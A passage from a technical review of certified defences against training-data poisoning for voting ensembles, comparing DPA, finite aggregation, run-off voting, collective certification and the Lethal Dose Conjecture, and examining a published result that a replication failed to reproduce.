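Differences in certified fraction are hard to weigh against training compute because their size depends on how steep the curve is at the chosen number of poisons. The number of poisons at which the certified fraction falls to 50% is a more stable measure. The table gives this number for CIFAR-10 with k = 50, linearly interpolated between the published budgets. The second column gives the number of models to train, which is also the number to run on each image.

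| Method | Models | Training cost (DPA = 1) | Poisons at 50%, Rezaei and colleagues | Poisons at 50%, Ooi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| DPA+ROE | 50 | 1 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| FA, d = 16 | 800 | 16 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| FA, d = 32 | 1,600 | 32 | 10.1 | not tested |
| FA+ROE, d = 16 | 800 | 16 | 10.4 | just over 10 |
| FA+ROE, d = 32 | 1,600 | 32 | 10.9 | not tested |
| DPA*+ROE, d = 16 | 800 | 16 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
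| DPA*+ROE, d = 32 | 1,600 | 32 | 18.9 | 11.2 |

Certified radii are whole numbers, so the decimals are useful only for comparison. They are also slightly too low, because the certified fraction falls faster as the number of poisons rises, so a straight line between two points lies below the curve. The 8.5 for DPA is consistent with Levine and Feizi's median radius of 9.

Leaving aside the last row, which needs separate treatment, the run-off adds about one poison to DPA's certificate with no extra training. FA with d = 16 adds about the same amount but takes 16 times as much training, and doubling that training adds another 0.6. For a defender who already uses the run-off, 16 times as much training adds a further 0.8 poisons with FA or 1.6 with DPA*.

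The other datasets give similar rankings. On GTSRB with k = 50, the certified fraction falls to 50% at 19.7 poisons for DPA and 19.2 for FA with d = 16. FA+ROE with the same d reaches 20.1 and DPA*+ROE 21.8. On MNIST, the figures are about 440 for DPA and, with d = 16, about 441 for FA, 454 for FA+ROE and 479 for DPA*+ROE. FA alone takes 16 times as much training as DPA but barely changes the median radius on either dataset, while DPA*+ROE increases it by about a tenth.

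FA does better when the base models are weak. On CIFAR-10 with k = 250, where each model trains on only about 200 images, FA overtakes DPA* as d grows. The certified fractions in the table all use the run-off.

| Poisons | FA, d = 8 | DPA*, d = 8 | FA, d = 16 | DPA*, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.80% | 47.14% | 48.33% | 46.88% |
| 20 | 38.56% | 39.32% | 40.71% | 39.50% |
| 40 | 23.61% | 25.41% | 26.38% | 25.49% |
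| 50 | 17.86% | 19.68% | 20.52% | 19.83% |
| 60 | 13.06% | 15.02% | 14.64% | 15.04% |

Doubling d from 8 to 16 adds 1.5 to 2.8 points to FA and almost nothing to DPA*. Each model has so little data that the shortage may cause more errors than training noise does, and averaging over seeds can't make up for missing data. Votes are also closer, and overlapping subsets can improve the certificate most when votes are close. GTSRB with k = 100 lies in between. With d = 32, FA+ROE is slightly ahead at 5 and 15 poisons and DPA*+ROE at 20 and above.

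A defender could combine the two by training models with several seeds on each of FA's overlapping subsets. Neither Rezaei and colleagues nor Ooi reported results for this combination. The increases in training would multiply, so a spread degree of 16 with eight seeds per subset would take 128 times as much training as DPA.

### The reported gain of 12 to 27 points

In the abstract of the published paper, Rezaei and colleagues report that the run-off applied to boosted DPA (DPA*) improves on the previous state of the art, FA with a plurality vote, by around 12 to 27 points. This comparison changes both the method, from FA to DPA*, and the voting rule, from plurality to run-off.

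The next table separates the two as far as the published figures allow. It lists the setting with the largest gain on each dataset, and also the largest gain on CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 16. The last column subtracts from each gain the most that the run-off added to DPA* in any setting on that dataset, which leaves a minimum for the part that comes from using DPA* instead of FA.

| Setting | Poisons | FA | DPA*+ROE | Gain in points | From DPA* instead of FA, at least |
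|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, d = 16 | 500 | 31.97% | 44.81% | 12.84 | 9.35 |
| GTSRB, k = 50, d = 16 | 22 | 35.54% | 49.33% | 13.79 | 10.35 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50, d = 16 | 18 | 25.46% | 33.42% | 7.96 | 4.26 |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50, d = 32 | 20 | 19.93% | 47.61% | 27.68 | 23.98 |

In every row, more than half the gain comes from changing the ensemble. The comparison also favors DPA*, because FA is weakest against large numbers of poisons. At 22 poisons on GTSRB, FA with d = 16 certified about two points less than plain DPA, so DPA*+ROE was 13.79 points ahead of FA but only 11.60 ahead of DPA.

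Ooi's figures show how much each change to DPA adds. On MNIST at 500 poisons, adding the run-off raised the certified fraction by 4.59 percentage points, and then replacing DPA with DPA* (d = 16) raised it by another 6.84. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and 20 poisons, the two steps added 1.90 and 6.07 points. The run-off adds no training or prediction compute, while DPA* multiplies both by 16.

These large gains also occur where the curves are steep. The 12.84-point gain on MNIST corresponds to roughly 40 more poisons, compared with a median of about 440.

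### A row that a second set of runs did not reproduce

The upper end of the range comes from the row for CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32. Without that row, the largest gain over FA would be 7.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.79 points across all datasets.

Doubling d from 16 to 32 raised the certified fraction of DPA*+ROE on CIFAR-10 by 4 points at 5 poisons and by 20 points at 20 poisons, which does not fit the rest of the results. In the two GTSRB settings, the same doubling never changed the certified fraction by more than 0.41 points. To withstand 20 poisons, the winner needs at least 45 of the 50 votes in the run-off. It is hard to see why a second set of 16 seeds would bring so many more images to that threshold when the first set had already averaged out most of the noise.

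Ooi trained both versions of DPA* in this setting, with the same network design and training settings. The table compares the certified fractions with the run-off.

| Poisons | d = 16, Rezaei and colleagues | d = 16, Ooi | d = 32, Rezaei and colleagues | d = 32, Ooi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.87% | 61.67% | 65.99% | 61.72% |
| 10 | 52.71% | 52.79% | 61.51% | 52.95% |
| 20 | 27.47% | 27.43% | 47.61% | 27.56% |

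Three of the four columns agree to within a quarter of a point at every budget. Random variation in training cannot explain the difference in the fourth, because the original results for the two versions of DPA* differ by 14.62 points at 15 poisons, while the standard deviation between repeated runs of DPA and FA was at most 0.26 points. Rezaei and colleagues omitted error bars from their main results because they considered the variation between runs negligible.

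Ooi also retrained DPA and DPA+ROE three times on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the guarantees varied for a single batch of 200 to 1,000 images. The standard deviations ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 points. They are larger partly because the batches are small, but are still far below 20 points. These repeats did not include DPA*, whose averaged votes should vary less than DPA's.

The close match at d = 16 makes it unlikely that Ooi's code implements DPA* badly. The 47.61% probably does not come from the procedure the paper describes, and 32 seeds probably help about as much as 16. But one failed replication doesn't identify the cause. Rezaei and colleagues may have used different training settings for that ensemble, or entered results from another experiment in the wrong row.

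According to the paper, the run-off never added more than 3.70 points to DPA* on CIFAR-10. If that maximum includes the row in question, DPA* with a plurality vote must already have certified at least 43.91% of images at 20 poisons. The unusual result would then come from the models or their recorded scores, not from the calculation of the run-off certificate.

According to the paper, better base models trained on augmented data can improve DPA further, but its experiments left them out to keep the comparison with FA fair. An ensemble of such models might well produce a flatter curve like the one in this row, but this is only a guess. Neither the paper nor its page in the conference proceedings explains the curve. As of January 2026, that page carried no correction, and its abstract still gave the range of 12 to 27 points. Ooi's code is public, so others can repeat the second set of runs.

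Ooi's own GTSRB results are also anomalous, because the certified fractions for DPA+ROE and DPA*+ROE are identical at all four budgets (83.03%, 76.36%, 67.85% and 53.24%). Ensembles of 50 and 800 models are very unlikely to agree to the last digit four times. The guarantees for batches of images are also nearly the same, so Ooi may have certified one set of votes twice. The two methods' figures differ on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so the GTSRB match does not affect the comparison above.

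The GTSRB gain of 13.79 points has no independent confirmation, but Ooi's results provide some for the MNIST gain. Ooi's DPA*+ROE ensemble certified 43.87% of images at 500 poisons, slightly less than the 44.81% in the original paper but 11.90 points more than the original FA ensemble with the same number of models.

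## Exact guarantees by integer programming, for one prediction and for many

The certificates for finite aggregation (FA) and the run-off take little computation, because each reduces the attacker's options to a sorted list or a small table. FA's certificate gives up some strength for this speed, because it subtracts a model's votes twice if two of that model's buckets contain poison. An integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, can avoid this double counting by searching over the attacker's actual choices. The same kind of program can certify many predictions together against a single poisoned training set. This raises the published figures much more than certifying predictions one at a time, but the figures then measure a weaker guarantee.

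### Models that count twice

Under FA's shifts, two buckets share a model when the difference between their numbers equals the difference between two of the d shifts. There are d(d − 1) ordered pairs of shifts, so a bucket can share a model with at most that many others. With k = 50 and d = 32, the limit is 992 of the 1,599 other buckets. With k = 250 and d = 16, it is 240 of 3,999. (Random shifts produce some repeated differences, so the actual number in the first case is probably nearer 740.)

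The second setting has fewer overlapping pairs but certifies predictions against more poisons, and the two effects roughly cancel. In the first setting, ten random buckets fill 320 places in training subsets, but those places belong to only about 293 different models. In the second, fifty random buckets fill 800 places across about 726 models. Repeats make up 8 to 9% of the places in both settings, and their share grows with the number of poisons relative to k. An attacker would look for buckets that overlap less, so the slack in the certificate is usually smaller than the share of repeats here.

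A small example shows that the slack can lower the certified number of poisons by one. Sixteen models form a ring, with k = 8 and d = 2, and each bucket goes to two neighbouring models. Their votes, in order, are cat, cat, cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, cat, dog, cat, deer, cat, bird, cat, frog. Cat wins ties and has nine votes, and no other class has more than two. Dog has two, so cat's margin over it is 7.

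Two buckets reach two cat voters each and have a power of 4. FA's certificate adds these to get 8, more than the margin of 7, so it certifies the prediction against only one poison. The true radius is 2. The two buckets share the middle cat voter, so poisoning both changes only three cat votes, and cat still leads dog by six to five. The attacker does better with one of these buckets and a bucket that shares no voters with it and reaches one cat voter and one deer voter. Together they take exactly 7 off the margin, which leaves cat and dog tied at six, and cat wins the tie.

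In the earlier example with 800 models, dog led cat by a margin of 159, and seven buckets with a power of 23 each had a combined power of 161, two votes more than the margin. If at least two of those buckets share a dog voter, dog still wins when all seven are poisoned.

### An exact program for one prediction

Chen and colleagues wrote down a program that counts each model once, in their 2022 paper on collective robustness. It chooses which training samples to poison, marks every model whose training subset contains at least one of them, and recounts the votes. For FA, the program can choose buckets instead of samples. With one test input and one rival, it becomes

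maximise Σ gᵢAᵢ

subject to

- Aᵢ ≤ the sum of Pⱼ over the buckets j that model i receives
- Σ Pⱼ ≤ r
- every Aᵢ and Pⱼ is 0 or 1.

Here Pⱼ = 1 means that the attacker poisons bucket j, and Aᵢ = 1 means that the attacker controls model i. As in FA's certificate, the weight gᵢ is 2 if model i voted for the winner, 0 if it voted for the rival and 1 otherwise. The prediction is safe from the rival if the maximum is at most W − R − t.

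The result is tight under the black-box assumption. If the maximum exceeds the margin, an attacker who controls the marked models can change the prediction by making them all vote for the rival. So no certificate that uses only the votes and the make-up of the training subsets can give a larger radius. This holds for any fixed pattern of overlap, not only FA's shifts.

### Why the exact answer is hard to compute

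Chen and colleagues describe their program as NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. They try to prove this by rewriting it as a binary linear program, a type of problem that is NP-hard in general. This doesn't establish that their program is hard, because many easy problems can be rewritten the same way.

The conclusion is still correct. Suppose every model votes dog, and dog wins ties. The attacker then needs the smallest set of samples that reaches more than half the models. Finding it is a version of partial set cover, which is NP-hard. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) uses partial set cover to prove hardness for a related ensemble, which predicts the median output of models with overlapping training data. Both arguments allow arbitrary overlaps,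 so neither proves that the problem is hard for FA, where every bucket reaches the same pattern of models, shifted around the ring.

The difficulty disappears when the subsets are disjoint and there is only one input, even in Mohgaonkar and colleagues' more detailed program for label flips. They prove that it is enough to check when a rival overtakes the original winner, without requiring the rival to beat every other class. The task then becomes a knapsack problem with one choice per model, and the number of steps for each rival grows only with the square of the number of models.

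### Many predictions, one poisoned training set

Collective certified accuracy takes into account that an attacker must use the same poisons against every prediction. Suppose three models classify three photographs into two classes, and each model is wrong about a different photograph, so every photograph gets two correct votes and one wrong one. With one poison, the attacker can overturn any one of the three predictions, so the certified fraction is 0%. But poisoning a model can't add a wrong vote on the photograph it already misclassified, so that prediction stays correct whichever model the attacker chooses, and the collective certified accuracy is 33%.

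To compute this number, Chen and colleagues give the program a single set of poisons shared by all test inputs, and a separate recount for each input. The program maximises the number of originally correct predictions that a rival class can overturn, and the number of correct predictions left is the guarantee. Rezaei and colleagues point out that this certifies the test accuracy without certifying any specific data point. A hospital could learn that at least 80 of 100 diagnoses would survive an attack, but not which ones. The guarantee also applies only to the inputs in the calculation. For a system that receives inputs a few at a time, Chen and colleagues suggest including all its past predictions.

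Wang and colleagues calculated collective accuracy for FA with one poison, where the defender can try every bucket. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, DPA had a certified fraction of 67.85% and a collective accuracy of 68.79%. For FA with d = 32, the figures were 68.92% and 69.34%, so its lead over DPA fell by about half, from 1.07 points to 0.55. The gains from FA and collective certification partly overlap because both exploit the fact that a poison may reach models that did not vote for the winner. On almost every image, a bucket that goes to 32 models reaches some that voted for the winner and some that did not, so the attacker's choice of bucket makes less difference from one image to the next.

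Trying every set of buckets soon becomes impossible. With 800 buckets there are about 3 × 10²² ways to choose ten.

Ghitu and Wicker apply the collective idea to conversations with language models. They count an attack as successful only if it maintains the change the attacker wants across several turns. The attacker has to use the same poisoned data at every turn, so one integer program covering all the turns gives a stronger guarantee than a separate certificate for each turn.

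### Splitting the test set

The collective program is hard to solve even when the subsets are disjoint. The attacker can overturn a prediction with the thinnest margin by poisoning any one of the models that voted for the winner. To overturn as many of these predictions as possible, the attacker must choose a few models so that, on as many images as possible, at least one of them voted for the winner. This is again a covering problem.

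Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into batches, find the greatest possible damage in each, and add up the results. The total cannot understate the damage, because it allows the attacker a full budget for each batch. With one input per batch, the method gives the ordinary certified fraction. Larger batches give a tighter bound if the solver finishes. If it runs out of time, it returns an upper limit on the damage that is still valid but may be far too high.

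The best batch size is therefore a compromise. On CIFAR-10 with 50 disjoint subsets and ten poisons, separate certificates guaranteed 47.05% accuracy. A single program for all 10,000 test images, with about two seconds of solver time for each image still under consideration, raised this only to 48.48%. Splitting the test set into batches raised it to 51.13%. In a separate comparison for this setting, batches of 75 images worked best of those tried. Without splitting, the guaranteed accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of solving time, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount.

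### Hash bagging

Hash bagging, Chen and colleagues' alternative to random bagging, sends each sample to at most one model per hash function. The defender chooses the size of the training subsets and the number of models independently, and adds hash functions until there are enough models. If one function is enough, hash bagging is the same as DPA.

The collective program also becomes smaller, because its variables can represent affected models instead of individual samples, with at most one affected model per poison in each partition. With 50,000 samples and 50 models, this cuts the number of possible attacks from 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁵⁰, before the budget narrows it further.

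The main tests with overlapping subsets use two tabular datasets with two classes each, one from a bank's marketing campaign and the other on electricity prices. Each model trains on 5% of the data, so 20 models need one hash function and 40 need two. The table gives collective certified accuracy by the share of models that the poisons can reach. One poison can reach 5% of the models, whether there are 20 or 40.

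| Dataset | Models | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 78.31% | 74.64% | 58.06% | 38.81% |
| Bank | 40 | 79.14% | 77.18% | 52.36% | 37.51% |
| Electricity | 20 | 77.01% | 76.63% | 76.08% | 74.58% |
| Electricity | 40 | 77.00% | 76.61% | 76.13% | 74.57% |

Hash bagging does far better than random bagging, which guarantees nothing on either dataset once the budget reaches 15%. But adding the second partition doubles the training and brings no consistent benefit. Similarly, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, overlap between subsets didn't help. With 1% of the data per model, collective robustness increased until there were 100 models, enough for one partition to use every sample once, and then declined slightly as the subsets began to overlap.

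This is because the attacker chooses a model separately in each partition. To prove their program tight, Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can insert a sample with any value under every hash function. Each poison can then reach a voter for the winner in every partition, so overlap does not help the defender. If 16 partitions of 50 models cast the 800 votes of the dog example, each poison could take 32 votes off the margin of 159. The radius would be 4, as under the simple two-vote rule, while FA certified the same votes against six poisons.

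The worst case is realistic for insertions. If the hash functions behave like independent random draws, finding an image that reaches one specified combination of 16 models would take about 10²⁷ attempts, but an attacker with a single target only needs the image to reach some dog voter in each partition. If 48% of the models vote dog, about one random image in 126,000 (0.48¹⁶) does this. An attacker who knows the votes can find one quickly by making small changes to an image and recomputing the hashes. Removals are more restricted because the attacker can only remove images that exist. Among 50,000 training images, fewer than one on average would reach 16 dog voters, but the program places the same constraints on removals as on insertions.

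In FA, every image reaches one of only 800 fixed groups of models, so FA does not depend on how hard it is to find an image. Under the same assumptions, the expected number of these groups made up entirely of dog voters is about 0.006.

### A program for overlapping subsets and run-offs

Ooi extended collective certification to FA and the run-off election in a 2025 thesis. The integer program distributes a fixed number of poisons among the training subsets. Each test input has an allowance, the number of models the attacker can control without changing the prediction, and counts as lost if more models than that are affected. The allowance is the ordinary certified radius for DPA and the radius from Rezaei and colleagues' certificate for the run-off. For FA, the program places poisons in buckets, and a model is affected if any bucket it receives contains poison. Tracking buckets avoids the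 double count even for a single input, but the published results do not isolate the effect of this change.

The defender can also tell the program how many poisons each model is known to withstand on each input. In a test on two-dimensional artificial data with 20 models and five poisons, this raised the certified share of the input space from 85.11% to 98.96%. The method used to compute these numbers gives much looser bounds for larger networks, so the image experiments omitted them and assumed that one poison is enough to control a model.

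The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and ten poisons. The solver had up to 30 minutes per batch.

| Method | Certified fraction | Collective certified accuracy | Images per batch | Average time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 46.30% | 54.34% | 400 | 547 s |
| DPA+ROE | 48.99% | 56.24% | 400 | 143 s |
| DPA*+ROE, d = 16 | 52.79% | 58.41% | 500 | 95 s |
| FA, d = 16 | 48.16% | 52.86% | 40 | 356 s |
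| FA+ROE, d = 16 | 50.74% | 55.61% | 40 | 263 s |

FA certifies more images than DPA when each image is certified separately, but it is 1.48 points behind in the collective comparison. The batch sizes explain the reversal. DPA's accuracy was 50.50% when Ooi ran it with batches of 100, below FA's 52.86% with batches of 40. With batches of equal size, FA would probably still be ahead.

The solver cannot handle equal batches because FA has too many voters. An attacker can poison ten of DPA's 50 subsets in about 10 billion ways and ten of FA's 800 buckets in about 3 × 10²² ways, and FA's overlaps add further constraints. Certifying the 10,000 test images one batch after another would take nearly four hours for DPA and about a day for FA. DPA*+ROE would take about half an hour, because its 800 models cast only 50 votes. This gives a defender with limited solver time another reason to prefer extra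 random seeds to overlapping subsets.

FA's disadvantage grows with the size of the problem. With 20 poisons on CIFAR-10, Ooi had to reduce FA's batches to ten images and test only 100 images, on which FA's figure rose from 17% to 19%. DPA*+ROE rose from 27.43% to 33.90% on the full test set. On MNIST, FA would have needed a program with 19,200 voters, which Ooi did not attempt. DPA had 1,200 voters, and its figure rose from 77.24% to 80.87% with 300 poisons.

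### What the printed program counts

Ooi describes the certificates as optimally tight for a wide range of voting methods. The integer program printed in the thesis does not support this claim, because it does not record which class an affected model voted for.

The example of three models and three photographs, which the thesis also uses, shows the effect of the omission. Each photograph has an allowance of 0, and one poison affects one model. The printed program counts that model against all three photographs, including the one the model already misclassified, so it certifies 0%. The thesis's illustration correctly gives 33%.

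The same thing happens with any number of inputs when the models have no known robustness of their own. An attacker with ten poisons can put them in ten different subsets of DPA, and the program counts ten affected models for every image. An image is lost if its radius is below ten, whatever the batch size. The result would be the ordinary certified fraction of 46.30% rather than the reported 54.34%, so the code must do something that the printed formula leaves out.

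Counting only the affected models that had voted for the winner is correct with two classes, but can overstate the guarantee when there are more. Suppose cat has 24 votes, dog 14 and other classes 12, with an allowance of 5. If the poisons reach five models that voted cat and one that voted horse, the count is five, which is within the allowance. But all six models can now vote dog, which wins by 20 to 19. Chen and colleagues' program avoids this error because it recounts the votes for every class after the attack.

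Their results are a rough check on the DPA figures. With ten poisons and 50 disjoint subsets on CIFAR-10, collective certification added 4.08 points in their experiment and 4.20 in Ooi's run with batches of 100. This agreement makes a large error in the DPA results unlikely, though they could still be slightly overstated.

There is no similar check for FA, and its printed formula has another fault. It limits the total number of poisons counted over all models, but with d = 16 a single poison reaches 16 models and adds 16 to this total. A budget of ten would not permit even one poison, so every correct prediction would be safe and the certified accuracy would equal the clean accuracy of about 70%. The reported certified accuracy is 52.86%, so the code must again differ from the formula. The limit should apply to the poisons placed in buckets.

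Recording the votes and correcting the budget would make the program exact for DPA and FA under the black-box assumption, but not for the run-off, where a single allowance is used for both rounds. That allowance comes from a certificate that can be too low, as in the airplane example, where it gave a radius of 5 and the true radius was 8. A model can also matter in only one round. For example, a model that votes for horse but prefers cat to dog does nothing to keep cat ahead of horse in the first round, but its vote counts for cat in a run-off against dog. An exact program would need every model's first choice and its preference between each pair of possible finalists, for every input in the batch. It would also have to represent the attack's effect on both rounds.

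## Limits on what better partitions and voting rules can achieve

A DPA vote among k models cannot have a certified radius above k/2. Changing the voting rule does not raise this limit if the rule uses only the models' outputs and treats all classes alike. To certify a much larger radius, the defender has to increase k without making the base models too inaccurate, or prove that a model can withstand more than one poison.

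### Why half the voters are enough

No voting rule that treats classes alike can guarantee the prediction of 50 models against 25 poisons. Suppose such a rule guaranteed "dog" for some set of outputs. If dog and cat were swapped in every model's output, the rule would have to guarantee "cat". But an attacker could use 25 poisons to control 25 models and turn either set of outputs into the same mixture, half original and half swapped. The rule would then have to predict both dog and cat for that mixture, which is impossible.

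DPA's tie rule treats classes slightly unequally. When all 50 models agree, the radius is 25 for a class that wins every tie and 24 for one that would lose a tie. In general, the radius for dog on one set of outputs and the radius for cat on the same set with the two labels swapped add up to at most k − 1.

A defender who cares more about one kind of error can divide that total unequally. A malware filter might label a file malicious unless at least 40 of 50 models vote "harmless". A unanimous "malicious" verdict then withstands 39 poisons, while a unanimous "harmless" verdict withstands only 10.

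Overlapping training subsets can raise the cap a little. In finite aggregation (FA), each poison reaches 1/k of the models, so controlling half of them takes at least k/2 poisons, and more if the poisoned buckets share models. But some bucket always reaches at least 1/k of the models the attacker does not yet control. By choosing such a bucket each time, the attacker controls more than half the models after about 0.69k poisons, or 35 when k = 50. Under the formula for an infinite ensemble, a unanimous vote withstands 34 insertions, which is nearly the same limit. FA's fast certificate captures none of this extra robustness, because it counts shared models twice and so never exceeds k/2.

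### How much room is left

The next table compares the cap with the number of poisons at which the certified fraction falls to 50%, interpolated as before.

| Setting | Cap | DPA | DPA*+ROE, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 25 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| GTSRB, k = 50 | 25 | 19.7 | 21.8 |
| MNIST, k = 1,200 | 600 | about 440 | about 479 |

On GTSRB, the best method already reaches 87% of the cap, so even a perfect voting rule could raise the number of poisons certified against by only about three. On MNIST, it reaches 80%. CIFAR-10 leaves more room for improvement, but the ensemble misclassifies about 30% of its test images even without an attack, and those images can never count towards the certified fraction.

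Increasing k raises the cap but leaves less data for each model. The tradeoff is severe when labels are scarce, as *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* shows on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven classes. With 281 subsets, the cap is 140 label flips, but each model has only four labelled papers on average. Even with 80 subsets, the vote is only about 40% accurate, compared with 78.77% for a single model trained on all the data.

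### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The less data a model needs, the further a defender can raise k. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed that the amount of data needed also determines how much poison any defence can tolerate, whether or not it uses voting.

For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner predicts the most likely label with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. According to the conjecture, no defence trained on N samples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned samples, where the constant does not depend on N or n. An attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make the defence no more accurate than a random guess by changing that many samples on average.

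The intuition is that if one in every n samples is poisoned, a random draw of n samples contains one poisoned sample on average. A learner that ignores its training data and always predicts the same class is immune to poisoning, so the conjecture covers only what the paper calls plausible learners, whose predictions must follow the training labels in a sense defined for each task.

Wang and colleagues analysed three kinds of task:

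- **One input per class.** With C classes, a learner needs on the order of C samples before it is likely to have seen the test input. The attacker can exchange the correct label with the one the learner is least likely to predict, throughout the training data. This alters about 2N/C samples and leaves at most a one in C chance of a correct answer.
- **Pure memorisation.** There are m inputs with unrelated labels, so only copies of the test input are informative. Learning takes on the order of m samples, and the attacker needs to relabel only the copies, about N/m samples.
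- **Gaussian classes.** Each class is a round cloud of points, and the correct answer is the class whose centre is nearest to the test input. The attacker replaces some samples of the second-nearest class so that its centre appears to be the nearest.

The Gaussian proof uses a more general argument about two data distributions that require different predictions on the same input. Let Δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/Δ samples to tell them apart. An attacker can make N samples from one distribution indistinguishable from N samples from the other by changing ΔN of them on average.

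This doesn't prove the conjecture for every task, because telling the distributions apart may take far more than 1/Δ samples. Suppose a single input is labeled "yes" 51% of the time and "no" otherwise. Finding the more common label with 90% probability takes about 4,100 samples, so for a million training samples N/n is about 244. But "yes" would lead a simple count of the million labels by about 20,000, and each poison, an inserted or removed sample, changes that lead by one. Even an attacker who needs to succeed only half the time would need about 10,000 poisons on average. With a 50.1% majority, the ratio of poisons needed to N/n is about ten times as large, so no single constant can cover all such tasks.

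The conjecture is therefore too pessimistic when labels are very noisy, but it is more plausible for tasks like the image benchmarks, whose labels are mostly unambiguous.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that n is usually unknown and hard to determine. They add that the conjecture can overestimate the power of attackers who can only insert samples and want to raise the overall error rate. In their tests on linear classifiers, poisons amounting to 3% of the training data raised the error by less than 4 percentage points for telling the digits 6 and 9 apart, but by more than 30 on a set of spam emails. They attribute much of the variation to how well separated and compact the classes are and how extreme the inserted points can be.

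### Constants and better learners

If the conjecture holds for a task, DPA is already optimal up to a constant factor. The defender can use the most data-efficient learner and set k to about N/n, so that each model gets the n samples it needs. If the correct class leads by a share δ of the votes, the radius is about δN/(2n), the same order as the conjectured limit. The same applies to FA.

Better partitions and voting rules can therefore improve only the constant. The constant is δ/2 under DPA's plurality vote, and no voting rule can raise it above 1/2. The difference can be large when votes are close, but it doesn't grow with the dataset. By contrast, a learner that needs half as much data lets the defender double k at the same accuracy.

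Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's base models with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made recipes for varying training images. These models matched the accuracy of the usual ones with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of the data on GTSRB. When they increased k accordingly, DPA tolerated roughly twice as many poisons on CIFAR-10 at similar certified fractions, and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

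For comparison, on CIFAR-10 with k = 50, the run-off raised the number of poisons at the 50% level by about 13%, FA with d = 32 by 19%, and DPA*+ROE with d = 16 by 32%. Training the augmented models takes three times as many passes over the data on CIFAR-10 and five times as many on GTSRB. This is still far less than the 16- or 32-fold increase for FA, and the compute needed for prediction grows only in proportion to k.

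The conjecture also suggests where to look for better learners. In earlier tests, a defence based on nearest neighbours had tolerated many more poisons than DPA when the required accuracy was low. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA a nearest-neighbour base learner that used the same image features, DPA achieved similar robustness. This suggests that the earlier advantage came from the learner, not from a better way of combining votes.

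On graphs, self-training plays a similar role. Each base model in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* adds guessed labels or connections to its own subset before the final training. Since it uses no other subset's poisonable data, one poison still affects only one model. Self-training typically restores the vote's accuracy to 70–80%. The paper's voting rule, which it calls a majority vote, is the same plurality vote as in DPA, with the same certificate. Adding a run-off would require no retraining, but the paper doesn't test one.

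### Other ways to count the votes

For disjoint subsets, the best possible certified radius for any voting rule is one less than its margin of victory. Here, "margin of victory" means the minimum number of ballots an attacker must change to alter the outcome, not the lead in votes.

The margin of victory can be computed efficiently for plurality with run-off. Xia (2012), in *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules*, showed that this also holds for all positional scoring rules, which give each candidate points according to its place on each ballot. Where the exact calculation is NP-hard, as for single transferable vote, a defender could still use a lower bound on the margin. The resulting certificate would be valid but may understate how much poisoning the rule can withstand.

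A voting rule can be easy to certify without being robust. With ten classes, the Borda count, a positional scoring rule, gives nine points to each model's first choice, eight to its second and so on down to zero. If all 50 models rank dog first and cat second, dog leads by only 50 points, and a poisoned model that puts cat first and dog last cuts the lead by ten points. Six poisons are enough for cat to win, whereas a plurality vote would withstand at least 24.

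A more promising rule elects the class that beats every other class head to head, if there is one. The prediction stands unless the attacker reverses one of those contests, so the radius is at least half the smallest head-to-head margin, rounded down. In the earlier example with 18 first-choice votes for cat and 16 each for dog and horse, cat would beat either rival by 34 to 16. Two poisons could eliminate cat from the run-off, but this rule would withstand nine. It would not help in the airplane, automobile and truck example, where airplane's narrowest contest is 30 to 20 and the radius is 5, compared with 7 under plurality. The defender would also need a separately certified fallback for inputs where no class beats all the others.

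Any voting rule that uses more than each model's top prediction depends on scores that may be less reliable. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge this for the run-off, but argue that the second round requires only an easy choice between two classes and that even imperfect information makes the attacker's task harder.

That defence is weaker for rules that use full rankings. A ranking of ten classes contains 45 pairwise comparisons, and only nine involve the correct class. Training rewards a model for scoring the correct class highest but does little to put the wrong classes in a meaningful order. For a photograph of a cat, a model may have learned to score cat above truck but nothing useful about whether truck should come above ship. The Borda count uses all these comparisons, and single transferable vote can depend on a model's fourth or fifth choice once its earlier choices are eliminated.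 The head-to-head rule avoids much of the problem when the correct class wins, because only the comparisons with that class then matter.

### A run-off among models that see different features

Run-off voting has also been useful in feature partition aggregation, the method in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* that divides the data by feature instead of by sample. For images, each model sees every training image but only its own share of pixel positions, so the certificate is measured in altered positions, regardless of how many images the attacker alters at those positions.

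With plurality voting, the median certificate was 11 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST. The run-off raised these to 13 and 12. In a separate test with 180 models on CIFAR-10, the run-off increased the share of images certified against 24 altered pixels from 38.53% to 41.60%. That gain of about three points is similar to its gains against poisoned samples, so the second round's benefit does not seem to depend on how the defender divides the data.

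The choice of partition mattered more. Giving each model evenly spaced pixels instead of random ones raised the certified fraction by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. Overlapping feature sets sometimes did slightly better than a random partition but often did worse than evenly spaced pixels. A defender against poisoned samples has less freedom to design a good partition, because the attacker controls the content of inserted samples and the rule must assign each sample independently of the others.

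### When one poison cannot change a vote

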